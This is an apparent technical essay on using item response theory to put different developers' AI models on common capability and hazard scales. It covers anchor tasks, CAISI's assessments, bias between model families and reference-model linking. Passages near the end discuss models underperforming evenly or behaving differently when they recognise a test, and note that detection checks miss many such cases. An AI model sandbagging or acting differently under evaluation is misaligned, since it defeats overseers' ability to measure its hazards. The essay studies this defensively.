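The 2PL gives more weight to tasks on which success correlates more strongly with success on other tasks. That usually makes sense, but it could be a mistake in a hazard test. Whether a model knows one obscure fact about a pathogen may have little to do with its general ability in biology, so the 2PL would give little weight to a task about that fact, even if the fact is what an attacker lacks.

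The 2PL tends to fit real data better than the 1PL. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted both to results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, most of which test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the 1PL's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight.

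### Estimating both sides at once

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes how to estimate both from a table of successes and failures. The analyst starts with rough abilities, such as each model's score in logits, and finds the difficulties that make the observed results most probable. The analyst then uses those difficulties to improve the ability estimates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

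This simple procedure is flawed because every model added to the table brings another unknown ability, so the task estimates never converge on the truth, however many models there are. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids the procedure for this reason. Similarly, every added task brings another unknown difficulty, so the ability estimates don't converge when there are many tasks and few models, as is usual in AI testing. If two models attempt a huge number of tasks, the procedure estimates the gap between them at twice its true size. With 35 models on every task, the exaggeration is only about 3 per cent. The usual remedy is to assume that abilities, difficulties or both follow a bell curve, and to average over that curve instead of estimating every value separately.

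The scale's zero is arbitrary, as the two accounts of developer B's results showed. In the 2PL the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving every discrimination leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore fix both the zero and the unit by convention, so an ability of 2 does not by itself indicate how dangerous a model is.

### Two models with no tasks in common

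Suppose developers A and B have each run their own model only on their own suite. Two open-weight models, one older and one newer, have been run on a public benchmark. Each set has 100 tasks of roughly equal difficulty.

| | A's suite | Public benchmark | B's suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 60% | – | – |
| Older open model | 50% | 38% | – |
| Newer open model | – | 60% | 46% |
| B's model | – | – | 45% |

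If the difficulty of A's suite is set at 0, A's model has an ability of 0.41 logits and the older open model has an ability of 0. The older model scored 38 per cent on the public benchmark, or −0.49 logits, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 0.49. The newer model scored 0.41 logits on the same benchmark, so its ability is 0.90. It scored 46 per cent on B's suite, or −0.16 logits, so B's suite has a difficulty of 1.06. B's model scored −0.20 logits on that suite, so its ability is 0.86, which is 0.45 above that of A's model.

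If the older model hadn't been tested on the public benchmark, the table would split into two parts with no model or task in common, and the data wouldn't show where one part sits on the scale relative to the other. Software may still produce numbers, but any comparison between the parts would come from the software's assumptions.

A long chain of comparisons also adds error. If all attempts are independent, B's lead of 0.45 logits has a standard error of about 0.50, because it depends on six scores. Running both companies' models on the same 100 tasks would reduce it to about 0.29. Extra links would also reduce the error, and IRT software uses all the links at once.

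In real tables of results, benchmarks often have few models in common. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from benchmarks for AI agents, repeats one of its analyses with increasingly strict requirements for overlap. Each model must appear in at least two benchmarks. 28 benchmarks qualify if each needs results from at least five models, but only nine qualify if each needs at least fifteen.

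### How the US government uses it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), is the part of NIST that tests AI models. In May it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI fitted a 1PL to 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It also controlled the models' token budgets and the software around them, which removes some of the differences in elicitation that make it hard to compare results between companies.

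CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A 200-point lead means roughly three times the odds of solving a task, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. One logit is therefore about 174 points. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95 per cent interval of ±28 points. The 460-point gap is 2.65 logits, which gives GPT-5.5 14 times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a task. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 should succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

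The gap that IRT estimates between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 is larger than their benchmark percentages suggest. Among the benchmarks on which both models scored below 100 per cent, the widest gap was only 1.65 logits, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges where GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 32 per cent. The percentages probably understate the gap because, as with the mixed suite, easy tasks that both models solve and hard tasks that both fail pull their averages closer together. IRT estimates each task's difficulty, so it can correct for this.

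CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the 285 challenges and used IRT to estimate its score on the whole set as 32 per cent. This is possible because other models' results show how hard the remaining challenges are.

### Is the lag really eight months?

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the frontier because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites shorter estimates of three to six months from DeepSeek's own technical paper and roughly seven months from other sources. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found that the model performed about as well as American models that were only two months old.

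Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. This comparison is not between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI describes the average gap of 8 index points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than six months apart. The same gap in points can therefore correspond to different lags in months, depending on how fast the leading models were improving at the time.

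Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objected to treating the distance between open and closed models as a single number, because this hides which capabilities the models have. He wrote before CAISI's report and about a different index, but CAISI's results illustrate his point. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 by 199 points overall, and scored 14 percentage points higher on the hacking challenges and 16 higher on PortBench, a private programming test. But DeepSeek V4 led on four of the five science and mathematics benchmarks and trailed by one point on the fifth. Several of those benchmarks are close to saturated, so they may conceal a real gap. Still, someone who cared mainly about science would estimate a shorter lag from the same data.

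The closest CAISI comes to a reply is saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results. Some of the benchmarks are also private, so DeepSeek is less likely to have trained on them. This is a good answer to the suspicion that CAISI picked tests on which the Chinese model would do badly. It doesn't answer Lambert, because giving five domains equal weight is still a choice, and different weights would give a different lag. The next section covers whether a single ability can describe these models at all.

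### A separate scale for hacking

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) partly addresses this problem by fitting two scales, one for overall capability and one for cyber capability. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model scored close to GPT-5.2, then six months old, on the overall scale and close to Opus 4.6, then four months old, on the cyber scale. The cyber scale is more useful for judging hazards, because strength in mathematics can't make up for weakness in hacking.

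The scales also use results from older benchmarks, such as Cybench and CVE-Bench for hacking. These help to connect old models with new ones, even if many of the old tasks are too easy to be informative about the newest models. But linking models through shared tasks doesn't correct for poor elicitation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so an evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have placed the model too low.

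Later in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put a third Chinese model on the cyber scale. The way Kimi K3 was hosted restricted the testing, so the two institutes estimated its position from one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks about turning flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The report gives Kimi K3 a wider interval than the other models, whose positions come from more tasks and more kinds of hacking.

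A wider interval allows for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at writing exploits compared with other kinds of hacking. The institutes had a partial check on this from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. The models came in the same order on ExploitBench, so the ranking looks fairly safe, though the size of the gaps is less certain.

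### What if only averages are public?

CAISI has results for individual tasks because it runs the tests. Developers often publish only a model's average on each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to such data by treating a whole benchmark much as IRT treats a task:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope of the curve. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The curve is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small improvement in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most.

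The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks so that the rest overlapped enough. They fixed the scale by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI uses a rescaled and regularly updated version as its Epoch Capabilities Index.

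The formula fits reasonably well, accounting on average for 81 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But some developers' models are consistently better at coding or at images than their overall capability predicts.

Using averages has several drawbacks. If somebody splits a benchmark into two halves and lists them separately, it counts about twice as much, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, even though the answers haven't changed. Averages also can't show that two models with equal scores solved quite different tasks. The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate when no model does well on it, and the researchers suspect that their estimates are too high.

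Epoch also combines its own test results with results from outside sources, which often used different software for different models. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of such software differences. If one company's results came mainly from an evaluator whose scores tend to be high, and another's from an evaluator whose scores tend to be low, the index would treat part of that gap as a difference in capability.

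### Near-duplicate benchmarks

Lin and Lin (2026) address the double-counting problem in *Balance of Benchmarks*. They use 5,371 scores that developers reported themselves, covering 354 model versions and 148 benchmarks, which is close to the data that someone comparing hazard results would have. Only 10.3 per cent of the possible pairs of model version and benchmark have a score.

The method fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark and then reduces the weight of benchmarks that resemble others. A language model turns each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the closeness of two lists determines how similar the benchmarks are, on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark, including itself. A benchmark that resembles no other gets a weight of 1, while two identical benchmarks get half each, so together they count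 once.

To test this, the researchers added copies of existing benchmarks to the data. The copies moved each model by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights, and 0.63 with the new weights. The new weights didn't make the rankings better at predicting results on benchmarks left out of the fit. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a curated list of ten did improve those predictions, raising the average rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.84 in the stricter of two comparisons.

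Weighting could help with hazard results because a company might report five similar tests on which its model looks safe. Lin and Lin found that giving each benchmark one fixed weight can backfire when models have results on different benchmarks, and solved this by calculating the weights separately for each model. But tests with similar descriptions can still differ. Lin and Lin also identified 38 benchmarks on which developers had used conflicting procedures, which no system of weights can correct for.

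### Few models and many tasks

Psychologists developed IRT for exams with thousands of candidates and perhaps a few dozen questions. AI benchmarks usually have many tasks and few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test how much this difference matters. They took realistic task difficulties and model abilities from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial results under three versions of IRT. Because they knew the true values, they could check how well four estimation methods recovered them. The study covered 18,000 combinations of conditions.

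The results show that traditional methods can need too much computation to be practical on large benchmarks. Faster methods can handle those benchmarks, but may give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there are few models or when abilities don't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI. Models often form clusters, such as a group of small, cheap ones and a group at the frontier.

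Estimates of a task's difficulty are imprecise when few models have attempted it. Even when half the models solve the task, the standard error of its difficulty is at best about 2/√J logits, where J is the number of models. That is 0.09 logits with 500 models, 0.34 with CAISI's 35, and 1 with one company's four. Errors for separate tasks partly cancel out across a large suite, but with four models the difficulty of any particular task remains very uncertain.

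Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If every tested model above some ability level solves a task and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is infinitely steep. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the 25 tasks with the highest estimated discrimination in one half kept only 28 per cent of it in the other. Adding assumptions that rule out extreme values raised the figure to 68 per cent. By contrast, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared two groups of 500 models on 14,042 questions, and the two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.99.

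CAISI chose the 1PL for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, and that choice is defensible. The 1PL's assumption that all tasks discriminate equally is probably false, but 35 models may be too few to estimate thousands of separate discriminations well.

Assuming that abilities follow a bell curve can also make estimates too low at the top of the scale. Suppose the assumed curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new model has a true ability of 3. If the model attempts 20 tasks of difficulty 3 and solves half of them, its estimated ability is about 2.5, because the assumption pulls the estimate towards the average. With 200 such tasks, the estimate would be 2.94. A short hazard test would therefore tend to underestimate the models furthest above the average.

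### Which tasks does the margin of error cover?

A margin of error can refer to the tasks in the test or to all tasks like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report mentioned earlier, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions the test could have included. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually the measure that matters for hazards, since a real attacker won't choose problems from the benchmark.

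The researchers estimate it with a generalized linear mixed model, a close relative of the 1PL that treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Its margins of error therefore account for chance in which questions ended up in the test. In their tests, the model often gave narrower intervals than the usual methods, but it requires extra assumptions.

The method also shows where the uncertainty comes from. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of tasks on which the models averaged about 83 per cent. On questions about simple tables, a model tended to get the same result each time it tried a question, but its results differed more from question to question. On questions about logical fallacies, the reverse was true. To reduce the uncertainty, it would therefore be better to add more questions to the first set and more attempts at each question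 to the second.

CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, 21.4 per cent with a standard error of 0.9, shows how much the distinction can matter. If that error accounted for the chance selection of the benchmark's 41 tasks, the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks would have to be less than 6 percentage points (0.9 × √41). That seems unlikely, so the standard error probably applies only to performance on these 41 tasks. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported 24 per cent for the same model on the same benchmark.

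### What a hazard scale would need

CAISI's cyber scale shows that governments can build a hazard scale when they can run every company's models on the same tasks, many of them public. Biology is further behind. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The public safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed also mostly measure refusals. These benchmarks could support a scale of how cautious models are, but not of how much harm they could help someone do.

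To put two companies' private suites on one capability scale, an institute would need results for each task, not just averages, and enough models that had taken tasks from more than one suite. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which proposed the demand rubrics discussed earlier, points out that IRT can't predict results on tasks that weren't part of the estimation, and that the estimates depend on which models took part. An institute would therefore have to run each new secret task on a good number of models already on the scale before using it to judge another model.

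The most dangerous part of the scale is also the hardest to measure. If every model fails a task, we know only that it is too hard for those models, and a difficulty of 5 logits fits the data about as well as one of 10. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in 41 tasks. Researchers can estimate the difficulty of that outcome only because the strongest models achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

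Long attacks are also hard to fit into IRT, which normally assumes that, given a model's ability, its result on one task tells us nothing about its result on another. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that in tests of agents a single item is a whole episode with many steps. If a model gets stuck at step 17 of a 32-step attack, counting the remaining 15 steps as separate failures would make the margin of error far too small. An institute could treat the attack as one task with several possible scores, but it would then need many different attacks to place a model precisely on the scale.

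A hazard scale would also need evidence that the models performed as well as they could. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with maximum caution because they were being tested, which shifted the models' estimated position on a benchmark of harmful requests by a median of 1.69 logits. IRT can flag odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves hard ones, but a model that underperforms evenly looks much like a weaker model. Checking for such patterns caught at least 80 per cent of runs in which a model changed its behaviour on only some tasks, but just 35 per cent of runs in which it did so on all tasks.

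Even with all these data, the scale wouldn't show the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Studies of how much models help real people could help identify that point, as long as they used models already on the scale.

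## Do the same tasks measure the same thing in every developer's models?

Anchor tasks and item response theory can put two developers' models on one scale only if the tasks reflect a single construct and relate to it in the same way in every developer's models. If a hacking task mainly tests skill in company A's models and willingness to obey in company B's, the analysis will still produce scores, but the difference between them won't measure a difference in hacking ability.

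### One construct or several?

If a set of tasks measures one ability, models that solve one task should be more likely to solve any other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the simplest IRT formula and uses it to find faulty questions. On nine benchmarks, its method flagged questions whose results fitted badly with the rest, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84 per cent of them.

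Positive correlations between tests aren't enough to show that they measure the same ability, because strong models tend to beat weak ones at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that tests of one ability should correlate more with each other than with tests of something else.

Safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how few underlying factors could account for models' results on eight of them. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and three explained 77 per cent. They call these three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their checks supported only two factors, but all of them rejected a single factor as sufficient. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

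Models that score better on some of the benchmarks tend to score worse on others. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that only look harmful. If company A reported HarmBench and company B reported OR-Bench-Hard, a model with a better "safety" score on one company's test would tend to score worse on the other's.

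A single benchmark can also mix several behaviours. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench requests. They fitted separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. In all five trials, the separate scales predicted results left out of the fit better than the best single scale did. The copyright requests differed most from the rest, probably because reproducing a song depends on what a model has memorised as well as on whether it refuses.

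*BenchMIRT* (2026), an analysis of 100 open-weight models by the American research institute Ai2, found a similar problem in WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Under the study's scoring, models score higher when they don't supply this knowledge. Scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning and no significant correlation with safety, so a high WMDP score in this group was mostly a sign of a weaker model.

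Capability benchmarks come closer to measuring one ability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. One general factor fitted the results fairly well. Adding a factor for each benchmark improved the fit, but some tasks were still related in ways that none of the proposed structures explained. Models with similar totals can also have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models whose totals differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. One did better on questions about adjective order and the other on logic puzzles.

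### Four levels of invariance

The second assumption is measurement invariance, meaning that a test relates to its construct in the same way for every group. Here each group is a family of models, usually from one developer. Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, and each includes the requirements of those above it in the table.

| Level | What must be the same in both families | What an evaluator can then compare |
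|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks reflect which ability | The kinds of ability each family has |
| Metric | How strongly each task depends on the ability (its discrimination) | Whether A's models improved more than B's |
| Scalar | How difficult each task is | A's model with B's, or both with one threshold |
| Strict | How large the random errors are | How often each company's scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold |

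Ranking two companies' models therefore requires scalar invariance. It does not have to hold for every task, but it must hold for enough tasks to link the results, and the analyst must know which ones.

### Matching models before comparing them

A task shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one model family than for another of equal ability. A difference in success rates isn't enough to establish DIF, because one family may be better overall. The usual tests therefore compare success rates between models matched on ability.

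The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts models into bands by total score and compares the families within each band. Suppose each company has 16 models, and the analyst wants to check one task:

| | A's models that solve it | B's models that solve it | Ratio of A's odds to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker band | 2 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 3 |
| Stronger band | 9 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 3 |
| All models | 11 of 16 | 5 of 16 | 4.8 |

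The ratio of 4.8 is partly due to A having more strong models. The method removes that part by combining the bands:

common odds ratio = Σ(A solved × B failed / N) / Σ(A failed × B solved / N)

N is the number of models in a band, and the sums run over the bands. The result is 3, so A's models have three times the odds of solving the task at equal ability. Educational Testing Service, an American exam company, treats a ratio above about 1.9 as large.

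Even so, 32 models are too few to establish the difference, because chance would produce a difference this large at least one time in five. With one attempt per model, an analyst would need at least 50 models from each family to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a threefold difference on a single task. Few developers have that many, and their models aren't independent of one another. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models.

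Logistic regression does a similar job without dividing models into bands:

log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × family + β₃ × (ability × family)

"Family" is 1 for A's models and 0 for B's. If β₃ is zero but β₂ isn't, the task favours one family by the same amount at every ability, which is called uniform DIF. If β₃ isn't zero, the advantage changes with ability, which is called non-uniform DIF. *Using Exact Tests from Algebraic Statistics in Sparse Multi-way Analyses* (2023) separates the two by first testing for any DIF and then testing whether it is uniform. Non-uniform DIF is a particular concern for hazard tests, because a task could be fair to older models but favour one company's frontier models.

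### What five biased anchors would do

In the earlier example, B's model led A's by 0.44 logits on 20 anchor tasks. Suppose that five of those tasks give B's family three times the odds of success at equal ability. Each of the five makes B's model look ln 3, or 1.10 logits, better than it is. Averaged over the 20 tasks, the error is:

5/20 × ln 3 ≈ 0.27 logits

B's true lead would then be only 0.17 logits, 0.27 less than estimated. The link between the two private suites would be wrong by the same 0.27 logits, because B's suite would be 0.78 logits harder than A's rather than 1.05.

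Running the tasks more often doesn't reduce this error. If repeated attempts shrank the standard error to 0.05, the 95 per cent interval for B's lead would run from 0.34 to 0.54 and exclude the true value. Adding more anchors doesn't help either if a quarter of the new ones have the same bias. Biases in opposite directions cancel out, so the error arises when the biased tasks mostly favour the same family. If eight of the 20 tasks were biased this way, the bias would account for practically all of B's apparent lead.

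### Why a task might favour one company's models

Companies train their models on different material. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that training a model on legal questions would raise its score on a broad knowledge test without raising its general intelligence. The test would therefore mean something different for that model than for one without the training. Similarly, if B's training included exercises resembling five of the anchors, B's models would do better on those five than their general hacking ability would suggest.

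Refusals can have the opposite effect. If they count as failures, virology tasks will look harder for a cautious company's models. Prompts and tools can also suit one model family better than another, as with the recommended prompt that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores. The format of a question can matter too, since some models do better when the correct answer is in a particular position.

Graders are another possible cause. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had different language models rate the same corporate transcripts on 13 qualities, such as clarity and uncertainty. The models' rankings of the transcripts had an average correlation of only 0.52. The choice of grader can therefore change results considerably, though this doesn't show that graders favour particular developers. Faulty questions and answer keys can also hurt one model more than others.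 Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on a set of school mathematics problems, about 5 per cent of which were invalid. It ranked second after researchers revised the set.

Models may also differ in how readily they recognise a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites research in which language models gave more socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires when the context suggested an evaluation. The shift was up to 1.2 standard deviations and was larger in more capable models. A propensity test that measures misbehaviour in a weak model could therefore measure a stronger model's ability to recognise tests instead.

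Person-fit checks, which look for odd patterns of passes and failures, can catch some of this, but they miss most models that become more cautious on every task. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caught 84 per cent of those cases by comparing a model's result with its own earlier results. The two checks together caught at least 94 per cent of runs, whether the model had changed its behaviour on some tasks or all of them.

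These figures are encouraging, but results in real hazard tests would probably be worse. The person-fit check also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models, by design. A new model has no earlier results to compare with. The researchers produced the cautious behaviour with simple prompts, and a model that deliberately hides its behaviour might be harder to catch.

### Has anyone tested for bias between developers?

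Few studies have tested directly for DIF between model families, and the two most relevant ones don't cover dangerous capabilities.

Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. With all requests on one scale, the Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 of the 398 requests for bias and logistic regression flagged 17. With separate scales for direct, contextual and copyright requests, the numbers fell to one and two. Much of the apparent bias may therefore have come from putting different behaviours on one scale. With a separate scale for each of seven types of harm instead, most of the remaining flags were on cybercrime requests.

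The study can't show that the unflagged requests are fair. With groups of 21 and 11 models, the standard error of a request's log odds ratio is at least about 0.74, so a threefold difference in odds (1.10 on the log scale) would be hard to detect among 398 requests. The separate scales could also have hidden real differences between the developers, because the researchers estimated each model's ability from the same requests they were checking.

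Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, had far more data, with results from thousands of models on five capability benchmarks. They looked for questions that favoured one of five model families, such as Llama or Qwen, an effect called differential item functioning (DIF). They then rescored models on the half of each benchmark's questions with the least DIF, keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty the same.

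The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of comparisons between model families reversed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 per cent of comparisons reversed when the two models had originally scored within one percentage point of each other. Using a random half of the questions reversed only 11 to 25 per cent of these. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. Differential item functioning (DIF) therefore seems to matter mostly for close comparisons, such as a developer's claim that its model is slightly less dangerous than a competitor's.

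Biased questions may also be hard to recognise by reading. Zheng and Yang had two language models label 250 high-DIF questions and 250 similar ones with less DIF, and found no content feature that reliably distinguished the two groups.

Whole benchmarks can favour one company's models too. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their common scale predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different abilities. If so, a set of anchors made up mainly of programming tasks would overstate Claude's ability on hazards that involve little code.

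Translation gives evidence of how large shifts in difficulty can be. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested about 100 models on the same questions in up to 11 languages. After adjusting for some languages being harder overall, 48.3 per cent of mathematics questions and 31.8 per cent of general knowledge questions differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively, at least as large as the bias assumed for the five anchors above.

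Discrimination varied across languages even more than difficulty did. On the mathematics questions, Kendall's W, the measure of agreement used earlier for safety rankings, was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Unrelated rankings would give about 0.09. These results compare languages rather than developers, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. Still, the finding is a reason not to let a Chinese company run anchors in Chinese while an American company runs them in English.

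### What to do with a biased task

The simplest remedy is to drop biased tasks. Analysts often do this through purification, in which they flag the tasks with the most DIF, estimate ability again without them, and repeat. They can also keep a biased task but give it a separate difficulty for each family, so that it still helps to measure progress within a company but no longer contributes to the link. Either way, losing five of the 20 anchors would raise the standard error of the gap between A's and B's models from 0.67 to 0.77 logits.

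Finding the biased tasks is harder, because the analyst matches models using scores that may be biased. According to *Item Response Theory* (2021), the Mantel-Haenszel method tests each task on the assumption that all the others are free of DIF. Violating that assumption needn't be a serious problem when five of 20 anchors are biased. B's family looks 0.27 logits too strong overall, so after matching, the biased tasks appear 0.82 logits too easy for B and the fair ones only 0.27 too hard. With enough models, the five biased tasks would stand out.

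If 15 of the 20 tasks favour B, B's family looks 0.82 logits too strong. The biased tasks then appear only 0.27 logits too easy for it, and the five fair tasks appear 0.82 logits too hard. An analyst who dropped the outliers would remove the fair tasks and increase the error in the link from 0.82 to 1.10 logits. If all 20 tasks were equally biased, none would stand out and B's models would look better than they are. An institute can't rule this out from the anchor results alone, so it would need outside evidence, such as records of what the companies trained on or results from realistic attacks.

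A correctly flagged task may still be fair. Briggs notes in *Differential Item Functioning*, a statistics tutorial, that DIF is necessary but not sufficient for bias. Maeda and Lu (2025) studied 42,180 questions written for American school tests in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose, so removing the questions that contained them would have removed part of what the tests were meant to cover.

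How the institute treats a difference in hazard tests should probably depend on whether an attacker would benefit from it. If browser exploits are easier for B's models because B trained them on similar ones, an attacker using those models gets the same advantage, and dropping the tasks would understate the danger. If the difference comes from a grader's preference for B's writing style, the institute should correct for it. Refusals are less clear-cut because an attacker may be able to get around them, so it makes sense to measure them separately from ability.

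A separate scale for each hazard would also help, as the HarmBench results suggest. But each scale needs its own anchors and enough models, and even a cyber scale combines different skills. Outsiders need results for each task to check for bias, which is another reason for the releases that *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes.

An institute can't be sure it has found every biased task, so it should also report how much bias it would take to change its conclusions. If up to five of the 20 anchors might favour either family by a factor of three in the odds, B's lead of 0.44 logits could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.72, even with no random error. B would still rank ahead, but the estimated gap could be wrong by more than half.

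## Can running the same reference models on every test suite link the results?

Developers that won't share their tasks can each run the same frozen AI model, called the reference model, on their own private suites. Each developer then reports how far its own model is ahead of or behind the reference model, without showing its tasks to anyone outside the company.

### The ranking reverses

Suppose a reference model solves 40 of developer A's 100 cyber tasks and 20 of developer B's. In logits, the results are:

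| | A's suite | B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −0.41 (40%) | −1.39 (20%) |
| Company's own model | 0.41 (60%) | −0.20 (45%) |
| Lead over the reference | 0.81 | 1.19 |

The reference is the same model in both columns, so its drop of 0.98 logits estimates how much harder B's suite is. B's model leads A's by about 0.38 logits (1.19 − 0.81), although its raw score is lower. The margin of error, calculated in the next section, is larger than that lead.

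This design also cancels out any handicap that affects every model on a suite equally. If B's testing software lowers every model's score by half a logit, B's model and the reference drop by the same amount, and the lead of 1.19 stays the same.

The benchmarking consortium MLCommons uses this idea to grade AI systems on harmful responses. *AILuminate* (2025) divides a system's percentage of violating responses by the reference's. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "very good", up to 1.5 is "good", up to 3 is "fair" and anything higher is "poor". The top grade, "excellent", requires a violation rate of at most 0.1 per cent. MLCommons' automated graders flag too many safe answers, but they also do this with the reference's answers, which reduces the effect on grades.

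Grader error doesn't cancel completely, though. If a system's true rate is 2 per cent and the reference's is 4, the ratio is 0.5. If the graders also wrongly flag about 2 per cent of all responses, the rates become 4 and 6 per cent and the ratio rises to 0.67, which lowers the grade from "very good" to "good". AILuminate gives all systems the same prompts, so it shows how to grade against a reference but not how to link different suites.

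### Common-person linking

Psychologists call this design common-person linking, because the same people take both tests. Masters (1985), in *Common-person equating with the Rasch model*, linked 14 reading test forms that had no questions in common. The paper compared two procedures, one based on the questions' difficulties and the other on people's abilities, and they gave practically the same results.

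The design suits secure exams because there are no anchor questions to leak. *Deepening Understanding of Common Persons Design in Score Equating*, a simulation study, found that 30 common persons spread across the score range are enough for reliable results. The common persons' other characteristics had little effect, much less than the length of the tests and the difference in difficulty between them.

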